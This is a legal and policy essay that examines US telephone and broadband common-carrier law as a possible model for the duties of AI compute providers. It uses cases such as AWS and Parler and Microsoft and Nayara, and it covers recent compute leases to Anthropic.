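# Telecommunications carrier duties as a precedent for the duties of AI compute providers

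## Phone companies, compute providers and the duties at issue

A telecommunications carrier transmits other people's telephone calls and, more recently, their internet traffic. A compute provider sells computing power that customers use to train or run AI models. Both own expensive equipment, sell the use of it, and mostly let customers decide what to use it for. Carriers in the United States have had legal duties for generations about whom they must serve, how they must help the police, and what they must do about customers who break the law. Compute providers have fewer such duties, and some people who want to regulate AI have begun to look to older industries for precedents.

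### What a compute provider sells

AI companies need computing power to train models on data and to run the finished models to produce answers, which is called inference. Both use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Data centers on that scale are expensive to build, and large ones cost less to run per unit of computing, so many AI developers rent computing power, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

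At the small end, the product is a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that software presents to the customer as a separate computer. A student can open an account, start a machine with one GPU, run it for an afternoon and pay for the hours without speaking to anyone at the company. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this self-service as one of five characteristics of a cloud. Two others are metered use and pooling, in which the provider assigns and reassigns a shared stock of machines among many customers, who generally do not know exactly where their work runs.

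Cloud services also differ in how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out processors, storage and networks, on which the customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software" (NIST, 2011), including operating systems. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer only uses the provider's application, such as web-based email. Platform as a service gives the customer an intermediate level of control. Customers run their own programs, but the provider manages the operating system and they must use tools it supports.

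Access to a finished AI model belongs in the same category as web-based email, because the seller picks the model, runs it, and can change or withdraw it. In May 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its customers about two weeks' notice that several of its Grok models would stop working. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes an angry user who had just spent time and money moving to one of them. A customer who rents bare machines does not face this risk, because the customer chooses the model. Heim and colleagues likewise exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models from their term "compute provider", but they include companies such as Meta that own large data centers and mostly supply themselves.

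The largest customers rent entire data centers. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, holds more than 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, puts its cost at $12.9 billion and its power at 340 megawatts. The chips belong to SpaceXAI, which Musk formed by merging xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceXAI rents all of them to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceXAI's Grok. Because SpaceXAI both sells access to its own models and rents machines to a rival, a law aimed at one of those activities would have to specify which one it covers.

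No one rents a whole data center by self-service. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and a second data center, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus put the price at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, and neither side can give notice before January 2027.

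A different sort of company may own the building that houses the machines. In July 2026 TeraWulf (2026), a data center developer, announced a 20-year lease of a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for about $19 billion. According to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, from the files of Kentucky's utility regulator, TeraWulf spends $3.5–4.0 billion on the buildings and site, and Anthropic spends about $10 billion on the server racks and other computing equipment. TeraWulf is a landlord in the ordinary sense, providing a powered building while Anthropic supplies its own compute.

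Anthropic seems to want more such arrangements. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity directly, as it tries to rely less on cloud companies. Vaughan, in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, puts the data center leasing deals Anthropic has signed at $530 billion. A legal duty that applied only to companies renting out machines would miss an AI company that buys its own machines and rents the building. Heim and colleagues think the law should also count the compute a company supplies to itself, which would cover this case.

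### Four duties

The first duty is to serve without discrimination. If a household asks for a telephone line and offers to pay the going rate, the phone company may not refuse because it dislikes the family's politics, or charge them more than their neighbours for the same service. In *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, the federal law of communications, section 201 makes it "the duty of every common carrier" to furnish service on reasonable request, and section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination. A common carrier is, roughly, a business that offers carriage to the public at large, though courts have needed more exact tests. Section 201 still allows different charges for different kinds of communication, such as day and night calls, or press and government messages.

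Wiretapping is a common example of a duty to build a capability for the state to use. Since 1970, phone companies have had to help when police bring a court order to listen to a suspect's calls. That help is of little use if the network cannot isolate one subscriber's calls and hand them over. By the early 1990s, police feared that digital and wireless networks were removing that ability. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, the act requires carriers to design their equipment and services so that they have the necessary surveillance capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* adds that carriers must make such changes only "wherever reasonably achievable". This type of law is a capability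 mandate, which requires a company to build an ability in advance and use it only when a lawful order arrives.

The duty to know the customer is prominent today because of telephone fraud. Anyone who wants to place thousands of calls must first buy service from a phone company, called the originating provider, which puts the calls on the network. When a new telemarketing firm asks for lines, the provider is supposed to find out who the firm is. The FCC rule, quoted in Telecom Ramblings (2026), requires "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, including knowing those customers. The FCC's reason, given in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), is that the originating provider can screen customers before they make any calls.

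That rule is vague about what a provider must ask a customer, and on April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed more specific requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), providers would have to collect and verify a customer's name, physical address and other details before turning on service, and penalties would be calculated per call.

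Most people have encountered the duty to stop unlawful use without noticing it, such as when a phone company blocked a recorded call that falsely claimed to be from their bank. In a release carried by Telecompetitor (2026), the FCC listed "requiring providers to block unwanted or illegal calls" among its measures against such fraud. Blocking requires more of a provider than checking who its customers are. A provider can verify an address when an account opens without ever looking at the calls, but to block calls it has to assess the traffic and refuse to carry some of it.

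These duties interfere with one another. A provider that screens new customers will turn some of them down, and if it also has a duty to serve, it needs a ground for refusing them. Telephone law can accommodate both duties because it requires carriers to meet only reasonable requests and bars only unreasonable discrimination. A ban on all differences in treatment would leave no room for screening, even of swindlers. The wiretap duty makes a network harder to secure, because the company must maintain a way to intercept subscribers' calls and keep everyone else from using it.

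### Duty and liability

A duty is what a regulator can require of a company and punish it for neglecting, whereas liability is what an injured person can sue the company for. People confuse the two, partly because one statute may contain both. Under section 202, a carrier that knowingly discriminates forfeits $6,000 for each offense and $300 for each day the offense continues. That money goes to the United States, not to the customer. Section 206 makes the carrier liable to the people it injured for their full damages and a reasonable attorney's fee. They may complain to the FCC or sue in federal district court, but not both.

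Under Section 208, the FCC may not dismiss a complaint because the complainant suffered no direct damage. A carrier can therefore breach its duty even when nobody has lost money, whereas a plaintiff suing for damages must show some damage to recover.

Lawmakers can impose a duty to check customers without making companies liable to fraud victims, or do the reverse. They could require phone companies to check every customer's identity but leave enforcement entirely to the regulator, so that a fraud victim could not sue a company that failed to check. Or they could impose no duty to check but still let victims sue a company that had knowingly helped a swindler. A safe harbor links duty and liability by protecting a company that meets stated conditions, such as acting on complaints, from liability it might otherwise face.

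Section 206 makes a carrier liable for damages caused by its own violations of the Act, such as refusing a customer it had to serve. Whether a carrier should also be liable for what customers do over its lines is a separate question. For a compute provider whose machines train and run powerful AI models, liability for customers' conduct could cost far more than liability for its own violations.

### Precedent, and the central question

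Telephone law is a precedent for compute in the loose sense of a model that lawmakers may copy, alter or ignore. It is not a precedent in the usual legal sense of an earlier decision that a court has to follow. No judge has to order a cloud company to verify its customers just because phone companies verify theirs.

Borrowing duties from other industries is common, and phone companies are one source among several. Heim and colleagues, who want compute providers to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, point to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them; banks, which keep records and act against money laundering; and communications companies, which in some countries must retain data about their customers' activities. A regulator can also apply an old statute to a new technology, as the FCC did when it brought broadband providers under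 CALEA. This route is shorter because it needs no new law, but it works only as far as the old statute's wording can be read to cover the new technology.

A rule is worth borrowing if the reason for it still holds in the new setting. The FCC puts the screening duty on the originating provider because that company deals directly with the caller. A compute provider deals directly with the AI developer, so the same reason applies to screening developers. But it often has no dealings with the people who use the developer's model, and they may cause some of the harm.

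The central question is whether a compute provider is a neutral carrier or is responsible for what customers do with its service. A neutral carrier would accept anyone who can pay, would not ask what the machines are computing, and would owe nothing for any resulting harm. If the provider is responsible, it has to find out who its customers are and something about what they are doing, cut some of them off, and perhaps pay when it fails to do so.

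Musk took both positions in the same remarks in May 2026, when he explained the Colossus lease. He wrote, as quoted by Willison, that SpaceX launches satellites for its competitors on "fair terms and pricing" and would supply compute in the same spirit, which is close to how a carrier talks. But he limited the offer to AI companies "taking the right steps" to make their AI good for humanity, and said SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if a customer's AI did harm. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does.

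Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity. A phone company's owner has much less say over comparable questions, because Congress and the FCC decide which terms are fair and which calls are illegal. A customer whom a carrier wrongly refuses can complain to the regulator or sue.

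## Common carriage in telephone and broadband law

The duty to serve is centuries older than the telephone. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, English common law placed special duties on tradesmen who followed a "public calling". They had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, charge fair prices and work with care and skill, and they were liable for almost any loss of goods in their keeping. Over time, the courts narrowed the group to carriers and innkeepers. Candeub (2020), in *Bargaining for Free Speech*, notes that customers then often had no choice of ferry or inn.

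Lawyers have long disagreed about what made these trades special. In the early twentieth century Bruce Wyman argued that they had monopoly power, while Charles Burdick argued that they had offered their services to the public at large. The difference matters when a carrier has competitors. A ferry with a rival at the next dock could turn passengers away on Wyman's view but not on Burdick's.

American legislatures wrote the duty into statutes one industry at a time. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid 2024) traces this history from the telegraph onward. An 1848 New York law required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they received them, but let them send newspapers' dispatches first. In 1887 Congress forbade railroads to charge unjust rates or give any shipper an "undue or unreasonable preference". It extended that law to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, and put them under the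 new FCC in the Communications Act of 1934.

### What sections 201 and 202 require

Sections 201 and 202 of the 1934 Act follow the railroad law in forbidding only charges and discrimination that are unjust or unreasonable. The Supreme Court had already explained in an 1892 railroad case that such wording allows sensible differences. For example, a railroad could charge wholesale and retail customers differently or give discounts for distance.

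Courts and the FCC now assess a discrimination complaint in three steps, though Reid finds that they often blur the steps together. They ask whether the two customers received "like" services, then whether the carrier gave them different terms, and then whether the carrier can justify the difference as reasonable. Suppose two neighboring shops order the same kind of telephone line and one pays twice as much. The services are alike and the terms differ, so the carrier must justify the higher price. If the shops had ordered different kinds of line, the complaint would probably fail at the first step.

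Carriers have won many of these cases. Courts have let them sell customized packages, treat customers in different states differently, charge the press special rates, and offer internet access to some telephone customers but not others. A federal appeals court wrote in 1996 that the statute's general terms leave "a rather large area for the free play of agency discretion". The FCC at the time therefore decides how strict the duty not to discriminate is, within limits that courts set.

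### What a carrier may refuse

A carrier does not have to serve someone who will not pay a reasonable price. Under an old definition, which the California Supreme Court adopted in 1951 and Candeub quotes, a carrier is liable if it refuses someone "without some just ground" when that person offers "a reasonable and customary price".

A carrier may also refuse anything that would damage its network, but it cannot be the only judge of what causes damage. In the 1950s AT&T, which then controlled most of the telephone system, objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the telephone to keep others from overhearing the speaker. The FCC agreed that the cup harmed the telephone system, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, an early wireless phone that connected to a landline. Later rules let customers attach any device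 that did not harm the network.

Unlawful use is a harder case, because the carrier has to decide what a customer is doing. In *Andrews v. Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Co.* (1949), as Reid recounts, a federal court distinguished refusing people "of bad character" from refusing service "for criminal purposes". On that view, a phone company must connect a convicted swindler who wants to call his family, but it may cut off the line if he uses it to swindle people. Some courts went further and held that a customer's right to service depends on lawful use. Federal law requires carriers to cut off service to gambling lines once the police give notice.

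A carrier may use suspicion of crime as an excuse to refuse service. In 1955 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against Southern Bell, which had denied May Pike a telephone on the allegation that Louis Pike ran a beer bar for Black customers. Reid calls the allegation a pretext. A company with no duty to serve could have turned her away without giving a reason.

A common carrier must disregard who its customers are and what lawful things they say, but it has never had to carry everything.

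### The NARUC test

These duties apply only to common carriers, and the 1934 Act gives little help in deciding which companies qualify. Its definition is circular because it says, in effect, that a common carrier is anyone who acts as a common carrier for hire. Courts have therefore turned to the common law. The test they use comes from two 1976 decisions, both named after the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state regulators.

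The second decision, the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), concerned cable television. The FCC had ordered cable companies in large markets to lease some of their capacity to customers, and had barred the states from regulating two-way, non-video messages on those channels. But the Communications Act leaves common carriage within a single state to the states. The FCC answered that cable companies were not common carriers, so the states had no claim to jurisdiction.

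The court disagreed, using a two-part test. First, the company must undertake "to carry for all people indifferently". Second, customers must "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing", meaning that they, not the company, decide what the messages contain. The leased channels met the first condition because the FCC's own rules required first-come, nondiscriminatory access, and the second because customers would control what they sent.

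A company can meet the first condition even if only a fraction of the public could use its specialized service, as long as it takes all potential users. It may also favor some of them, since the court did not object to the FCC tolerating lower rates for noncommercial users. A company is not a carrier if its practice is to make "individualized decisions" about whom to serve and on what terms. Its status depends on how it actually behaves, and it can be a carrier even if no law obliges it to serve all comers.

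The D.C. Circuit also held that carrier status applies to an activity, not to a whole company. A cable company could be a common carrier when it leased channels for two-way messages but not when it chose television programs. Both holdings matter to cloud companies, which sell many services and negotiate their largest contracts individually.

### Telecommunications and information services

By the 1960s customers were using telephone lines to reach computers, and the FCC had to decide whether computer services were common carriage too. In 1980, after two long inquiries, it separated "basic" service, which only transmits, from "enhanced" service, which adds computer processing. Common-carrier duties applied to basic services such as telephone calls, but not to enhanced services such as those that let customers retrieve stored data.

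Congress put this distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telecommunications service is telecommunications offered to the public for a fee. An information service is the "offering of a capability" to generate, acquire, store, transform, process, retrieve, use or make available information by way of telecommunications. A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

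Broadband seems to fit the definitions of both telecommunications and an information service. It moves data unaltered between a customer and a company such as Netflix, and it also lets the customer retrieve films that Netflix has stored. The issue rarely arose in the 1990s, because most people dialed in over a telephone line. The phone company carried the call, and a separate company provided the internet access. In 1998 the FCC classified internet access as an information service, but fast data transmission over phone lines as telecommunications.

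Cable companies then began to sell both halves together. In 2002 the FCC ruled that the combination was a single information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Brand X*. The Court found the statute ambiguous, and under the *Chevron* doctrine courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court therefore did not decide whether the FCC's reading was the best one.

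That left the FCC free to change its mind, and the dispute over net neutrality gave it a reason to. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favor websites for reasons of its own. At first the FCC tried to enforce this principle without classifying broadband as common carriage. The D.C. Circuit threw out a 2008 order against Comcast, and in 2014 it rejected rules from 2010, holding that the agency could impose such rules only on common carriers. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. The rules protected only lawful content and allowed "reasonable network management", so they kept telephone law's exceptions for illegal use and harm to the network.

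In 2018, under President Trump, the FCC reversed itself and dropped the rules. The D.C. Circuit upheld both of the conflicting orders because *Chevron* allowed either reading of the statute. In 2024, under President Biden, the FCC reclassified broadband again. That June, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which required judges to find the best reading themselves.

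The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the new rules aside on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*. Relying on the words "offering of a capability", the court reasoned that a company can provide an information service without processing or storing anything itself, as long as it gives customers the ability to do so. A broadband provider at least lets customers retrieve what others have stored. Both sides accepted that the websites and services customers reach through broadband, including cloud computing, provide information services.

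The FCC objected that under this reading telephone service would also stop being common carriage, because a telephone lets people obtain information by asking a friend or listening to voicemail. The judges replied that "information" in the statute means stored data, whereas a friend's words are created during the call. They conceded that voicemail may be an information service, but called it an extra that does not change telephone service's core function of transmission.

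This reply is the weakest part of the opinion, because the FCC's whole case was that transmission is broadband's core business too. The history gave the court stronger support. The 1996 Act states a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and the FCC had treated internet access as an information service for all but a few of the years since. For mobile broadband, the judges relied on a separate provision covering services connected to "the public switched network", which they took to mean the ordinary telephone network and not the internet.

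The earlier reversals had required only a new majority at the FCC, but the Sixth Circuit found that the statute has one best reading, so the agency could no longer reverse itself. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the decision meant that the FCC would generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acted. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that state net neutrality laws would stay in effect. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, called the decision a "major setback" in the group's *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*.

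Under the court's reading, a company that sells a household both telephone service and broadband over one wire is a common carrier when it connects a call but not when it delivers a web page, which is odd from the customer's point of view. The same statutory distinction appears in wiretap law, where CALEA exempts information services.

### The claimed bargain

Common carriers are often said to have a deal with the state: they give up the right to choose their customers and in return avoid liability for what those customers say. Candeub gives the fullest version of this argument. In his account, the government wants a communications network open to everyone, which only a dominant company can supply, and it grants that company legal privileges in return. These have included monopolies, the power to take land for lines, and protection from lawsuits.

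Defamation law supplies the main example. A newspaper that prints a reader's libelous letter is liable for it along with the writer, but a phone company that carries the same words generally isn't. If it were, it would have to listen to calls and refuse risky customers, which a common carrier is not supposed to do.

The law was less clear for telegraph companies. In *O'Brien v. Western Union* (1940), a federal appeals court reasoned much as Candeub does and found that a telegraph company's duty to serve included carrying defamatory messages. But other courts held carriers liable when they knowingly sent such messages, and Candeub acknowledges that carriers remained liable for messages that were defamatory on their face. A telegraph clerk handled each message and could read it, whereas a phone company ordinarily does not know what callers are saying.

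Telegraph and telephone companies received different degrees of immunity, and what they knew about the messages they carried explains this better than their duty to serve everyone, which both had as common carriers. The explanation matters when a carrier starts to monitor its traffic. If immunity is given in exchange for serving everyone, the carrier keeps it for as long as it does so, but if immunity depends on ignorance, the carrier may lose it by learning too much, even if it never turns a customer away.

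The exchange did not always favor the carrier. Early carriers had a duty to serve and *more* liability than other businesses, since they were liable for lost goods even when they had not been careless. The first NARUC decision described this as a "quid pro quo", in which the carrier bore a special burden of care in return for "the privilege of soliciting the public's business". Candeub accepts that the terms have changed over the centuries. But if the idea of a bargain covers both extra liability and immunity, a lawmaker cannot use it to decide which one should go with a duty to serve.

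Some carriers did make real bargains with the government, in which each side knew what it was giving up. In 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to connect its long-distance network to small independent phone companies, a deal that became known as the Kingsbury Agreement. Before then, some businesses had needed two telephones, one for AT&T's customers and one for a rival's. Reid doubts that the government can infer a similar deal merely from a company's decision to stay in business, and cites the legal scholar Christopher Yoo's argument that a license or franchise has to spell out the terms.

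Congress has also granted immunity without requiring neutrality. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for what their users post and imposes no duty to carry anyone's posts. Candeub regards this as a bad bargain and wants to add a mild duty not to discriminate. Reid replies that section 230 was never a bargain of that kind. Whichever is right, lawmakers can separate immunity from neutrality, so a company cannot assume that serving everyone will give it immunity for its customers' conduct.

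### Whether common carriage is one body of law

Reid's more basic objection is that there is no general law of common carriage to borrow from. He wrote after Texas and Florida restricted how social media companies moderate users' posts and defended the restrictions as common-carrier rules. He thinks people who argue this way treat three separate questions as one: which companies are common carriers, what rules they must follow, and how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech allows such rules.

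Reid criticizes the first part of the NARUC test, which makes common carrier status depend on whether a company holds itself out to the public. If a company is a common carrier only when it serves everyone alike, it can escape the duty not to discriminate by discriminating. This problem came up in the litigation over the 2015 net neutrality rules, which covered providers that offered access to "all or substantially all" of the internet. Judge Srinivasan, defending the rules, wrote that they would not apply to a provider that openly sold a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, objected that providers could therefore choose whether to obey the rules.

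Reid thinks the other tests also fail to distinguish common carriers from other companies. Almost any business affects the public interest. Many carriers have had competitors, and many dominant companies, such as airlines and office supply stores, are not treated as carriers, so monopoly is not a reliable test either. He concludes that in practice legislatures name the industries they want to regulate, and that the "common carrier" label adds little.

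The rules also differ by industry, so calling a company a common carrier does not specify its duties. Reid asks whether Google, if it were a common carrier, would have to deliver search results in some fixed order, as a telegraph company delivered messages. Search engines exist to rank some pages above others, so a ban on preferences that suits a telegraph office would defeat their purpose.

The best reply is Ray's *Off the Rails*, which argues that the law looks incoherent because judges merged two doctrines that each made sense. The first covered businesses that held themselves out to the public as carriers of people or physical goods, and it protected travelers and shippers because they were easy to exploit. The second covered businesses that used a power only the state can grant, such as a legal monopoly or the right to run lines across other people's land. These businesses owed service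 to the public because they had accepted a public privilege.

Ray traces the confusion to railroads, which fit both doctrines, and says *Munn v. Illinois* (1876) made it much worse. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the regulation of grain warehouses because the public had an interest in their use. He thinks the hard cases become manageable without that confusion. In his view, telephone companies and internet providers have a duty to serve because they rely on public rights-of-way, while social media companies have no such duty under either doctrine.

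Ray's second doctrine avoids the circularity Reid criticizes, because a company cannot shed a duty that comes from using public land by starting to pick its customers. But Ray reconstructs the law as it stood before the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, whereas Reid's complaint is about telecommunications law since the Civil War, so both could be right. Ray would also confine the "holding out" test to innkeepers and carriers of people and goods, which means giving up the first half of the NARUC test for the communications companies it was written for.

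The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it sent the cases over the Texas and Florida laws back to the lower courts. Ray observes that the majority did not mention common carriers. Justice Thomas wrote separately to urge the lower courts to keep using common carrier doctrine.

Reid's position is less sweeping than his claim of incoherence suggests. He grants that the circularity is less of a problem for internet providers, because their customers expect to reach the whole internet and no provider had publicly shown interest in selling a filtered version. His criticism applies most strongly to arguments that rely on the label, as when a state calls a company a common carrier and infers that it has weaker speech rights. It applies much less to a legislature that copies a particular rule, such as section 202's ban on unreasonable discrimination, and specifies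 which companies must follow it.

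## Whether cloud companies must serve everyone

US law imposes no general duty on cloud companies to accept customers. The Communications Act's duty to serve covers only telecommunications services, and both sides in the Sixth Circuit case treated cloud computing as an information service. Antitrust law forbids some refusals, such as those that two companies agree on to suppress a rival. Otherwise, whether a provider may cut off a customer depends on the contract, which the provider usually writes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in 2025, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

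### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network, popular with conservatives, that removed few of its users' posts. It ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. On January 9, 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night, and it did.

AWS said it had received reports of Parler users inciting violence and had raised them with Parler repeatedly over several weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler did not deny that the posts broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. AWS could learn all this from complaints and posts that Parler's users could read, without searching Parler's private files.

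AWS applied its acceptable use policy to Parler. The policy bans "illegal, harmful, or offensive" uses and "otherwise objectionable" content. The contract also made Parler responsible for what its users posted. These terms gave AWS much wider grounds for refusing service than a phone company has.

Parler sued AWS within hours of going offline. Its contract argument relied on a clause that gave a party in breach 30 days to fix the problem. Judge Barbara Rothstein found that the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend for any breach. Parler also alleged a conspiracy to help Twitter, pointing out that AWS had taken no action against Twitter despite similar posts. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed, and Parler had no evidence that the two companies had ever discussed it.

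On January 21 Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service. She said the public interest did not favor making AWS host violent posts so soon after the riot. The decision was preliminary and left Parler free to pursue its claims for damages. Rosenblatt reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021) that Parler meanwhile had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service.

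Under existing law, AWS could drop Parler for breaking terms that AWS had written. If AWS had had a common carrier's duty to serve, it would have needed to show that Parler's use was unlawful or that AWS had some other just ground for refusing service. AWS might still have won, because some incitement is a crime, but the court would have had to judge the posts by a standard that AWS had not set.

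### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the Israeli case, Microsoft could not simply read what its customer was storing. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

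Smith told employees on September 25, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

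A provider can see from billing records how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files are intercepted calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that bans certain uses but refuses to look at its customers' data will often depend on journalists and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

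Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed the decision with the ministry, but did not mention any outside appeal. The unit may not have needed one, because it appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to the Guardian's report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Microsoft's decision and said that Amazon had not acknowledged EFF's letters raising similar concerns.

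### Microsoft and Nayara

Nayara Energy, which is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in India. The European Union placed Nayara under sanctions on July 18, 2025. Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services ten days later. The sanctions were public, so Microsoft did not have to investigate anything. It was applying European law rather than a rule of its own, even though it is an American company and the customer was in India.

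Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licenses, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, alleging breach of contract, as WorldECR (2025) reported. Microsoft restored service on July 30, before the hearing. The court noted that the immediate complaint was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. The court did not rule on whether Microsoft was entitled to cut Nayara off, though Nayara called the outcome a decision in its favor.

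Nayara did worse against SAP, a German software company that stopped supporting it because of the same sanctions. The court refused urgent relief, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. SAP had argued that its contract was subject to EU sanctions and that it could not provide the service without its German parent, whose officials could go to jail for breaking the sanctions. Nayara argued in its petition, described in Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, that European sanctions have no legal effect in India and that it could not replace software customized for its operations over 18 years. The case was still pending in March 2026.

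A duty to serve would not have settled either dispute. Even a common carrier may refuse service that the law forbids, as US export rules forbid some sales of computing. In both disputes, the parties disagreed about whose law applied. A duty that covered only infrastructure would also not have helped Nayara, because Microsoft had withdrawn access to finished applications, not to rented machines.

### The holding-out test

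Without new legislation, a court could impose a duty to serve on cloud companies only if they were already common carriers. To be a common carrier under the NARUC test, a company must offer its service to everyone alike and let its customers choose what they transmit.

Standard metered service comes close to meeting the first condition, because a provider publishes its prices and lets almost anyone who can pay open an account on the same terms. Discounts for startups and large buyers do not rule out carrier status, since carriers may also offer reasonable discounts. The acceptable use policy is a bigger obstacle. A court that looked at the provider's conduct would probably not treat occasional suspensions as choosing customers individually. But if the court looked at the written terms instead, any provider could escape the duty by reserving the right to refuse whatever it finds objectionable,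 which is the circularity Reid criticizes.

The second condition is harder to meet because, although customers choose their own programs and data, the provider's machines process the data as well as transmit it. That rules out carrier status under the Communications Act's definition of telecommunications. A court could still rely on the older common law, but it would have to extend a doctrine about carriage to a business that mainly computes.

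Large, multi-year AI contracts fail the first condition, because the provider decides case by case whether to make a deal and on what terms. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was selective about very large AI contracts, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of its earnings call. He was wary of depending too much on one customer, of poor margins and of a bad fit with long-term strategy. On Microsoft's January 2026 call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some of its largest customers had bought GPU capacity for the chips' entire useful life. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the company's backlog of contracted sales.

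SpaceX is even less like a carrier, because Musk sets conditions on who may rent its machines. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that the original lease's short base term of 180 days also let SpaceX take the machines back if it needed them to train Grok.

The test would therefore protect a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon, but not a company that rents a data center to train one of the world's most powerful models. Lawmakers who wanted to cover the large contracts would have to name them in a statute.

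### Proposals for utility rules

Several writers have proposed such a statute, arguing that a few companies dominate cloud computing and compete with their own customers.

*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting cloud companies under the state commissions that already oversee electricity, because AWS, Microsoft and Google together control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure. The commissions would enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability, which makes it easier for customers to combine or switch providers. The paper cites the decision to cut off Parler as one that private companies should not make alone.

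They also argue that cloud computing suits this treatment better than search or social media, because it is not personalized and a provider can meter it like electricity. That description fits basic computing better than it fits the whole cloud business. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) support similar rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, but observe that cloud providers are moving away from uniform computing toward specialized hardware and software. A commission could easily compare the prices of two identical servers, but comparing two AI contracts with different chips, networks and delivery dates would be much harder.

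Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and worry about companies that operate in more than one of these. Their main remedy is structural separation, which would bar a cloud company from also selling models or applications. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with an exception, stopped railroads from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in. A railroad that owned a coal mine could otherwise favor its own coal.

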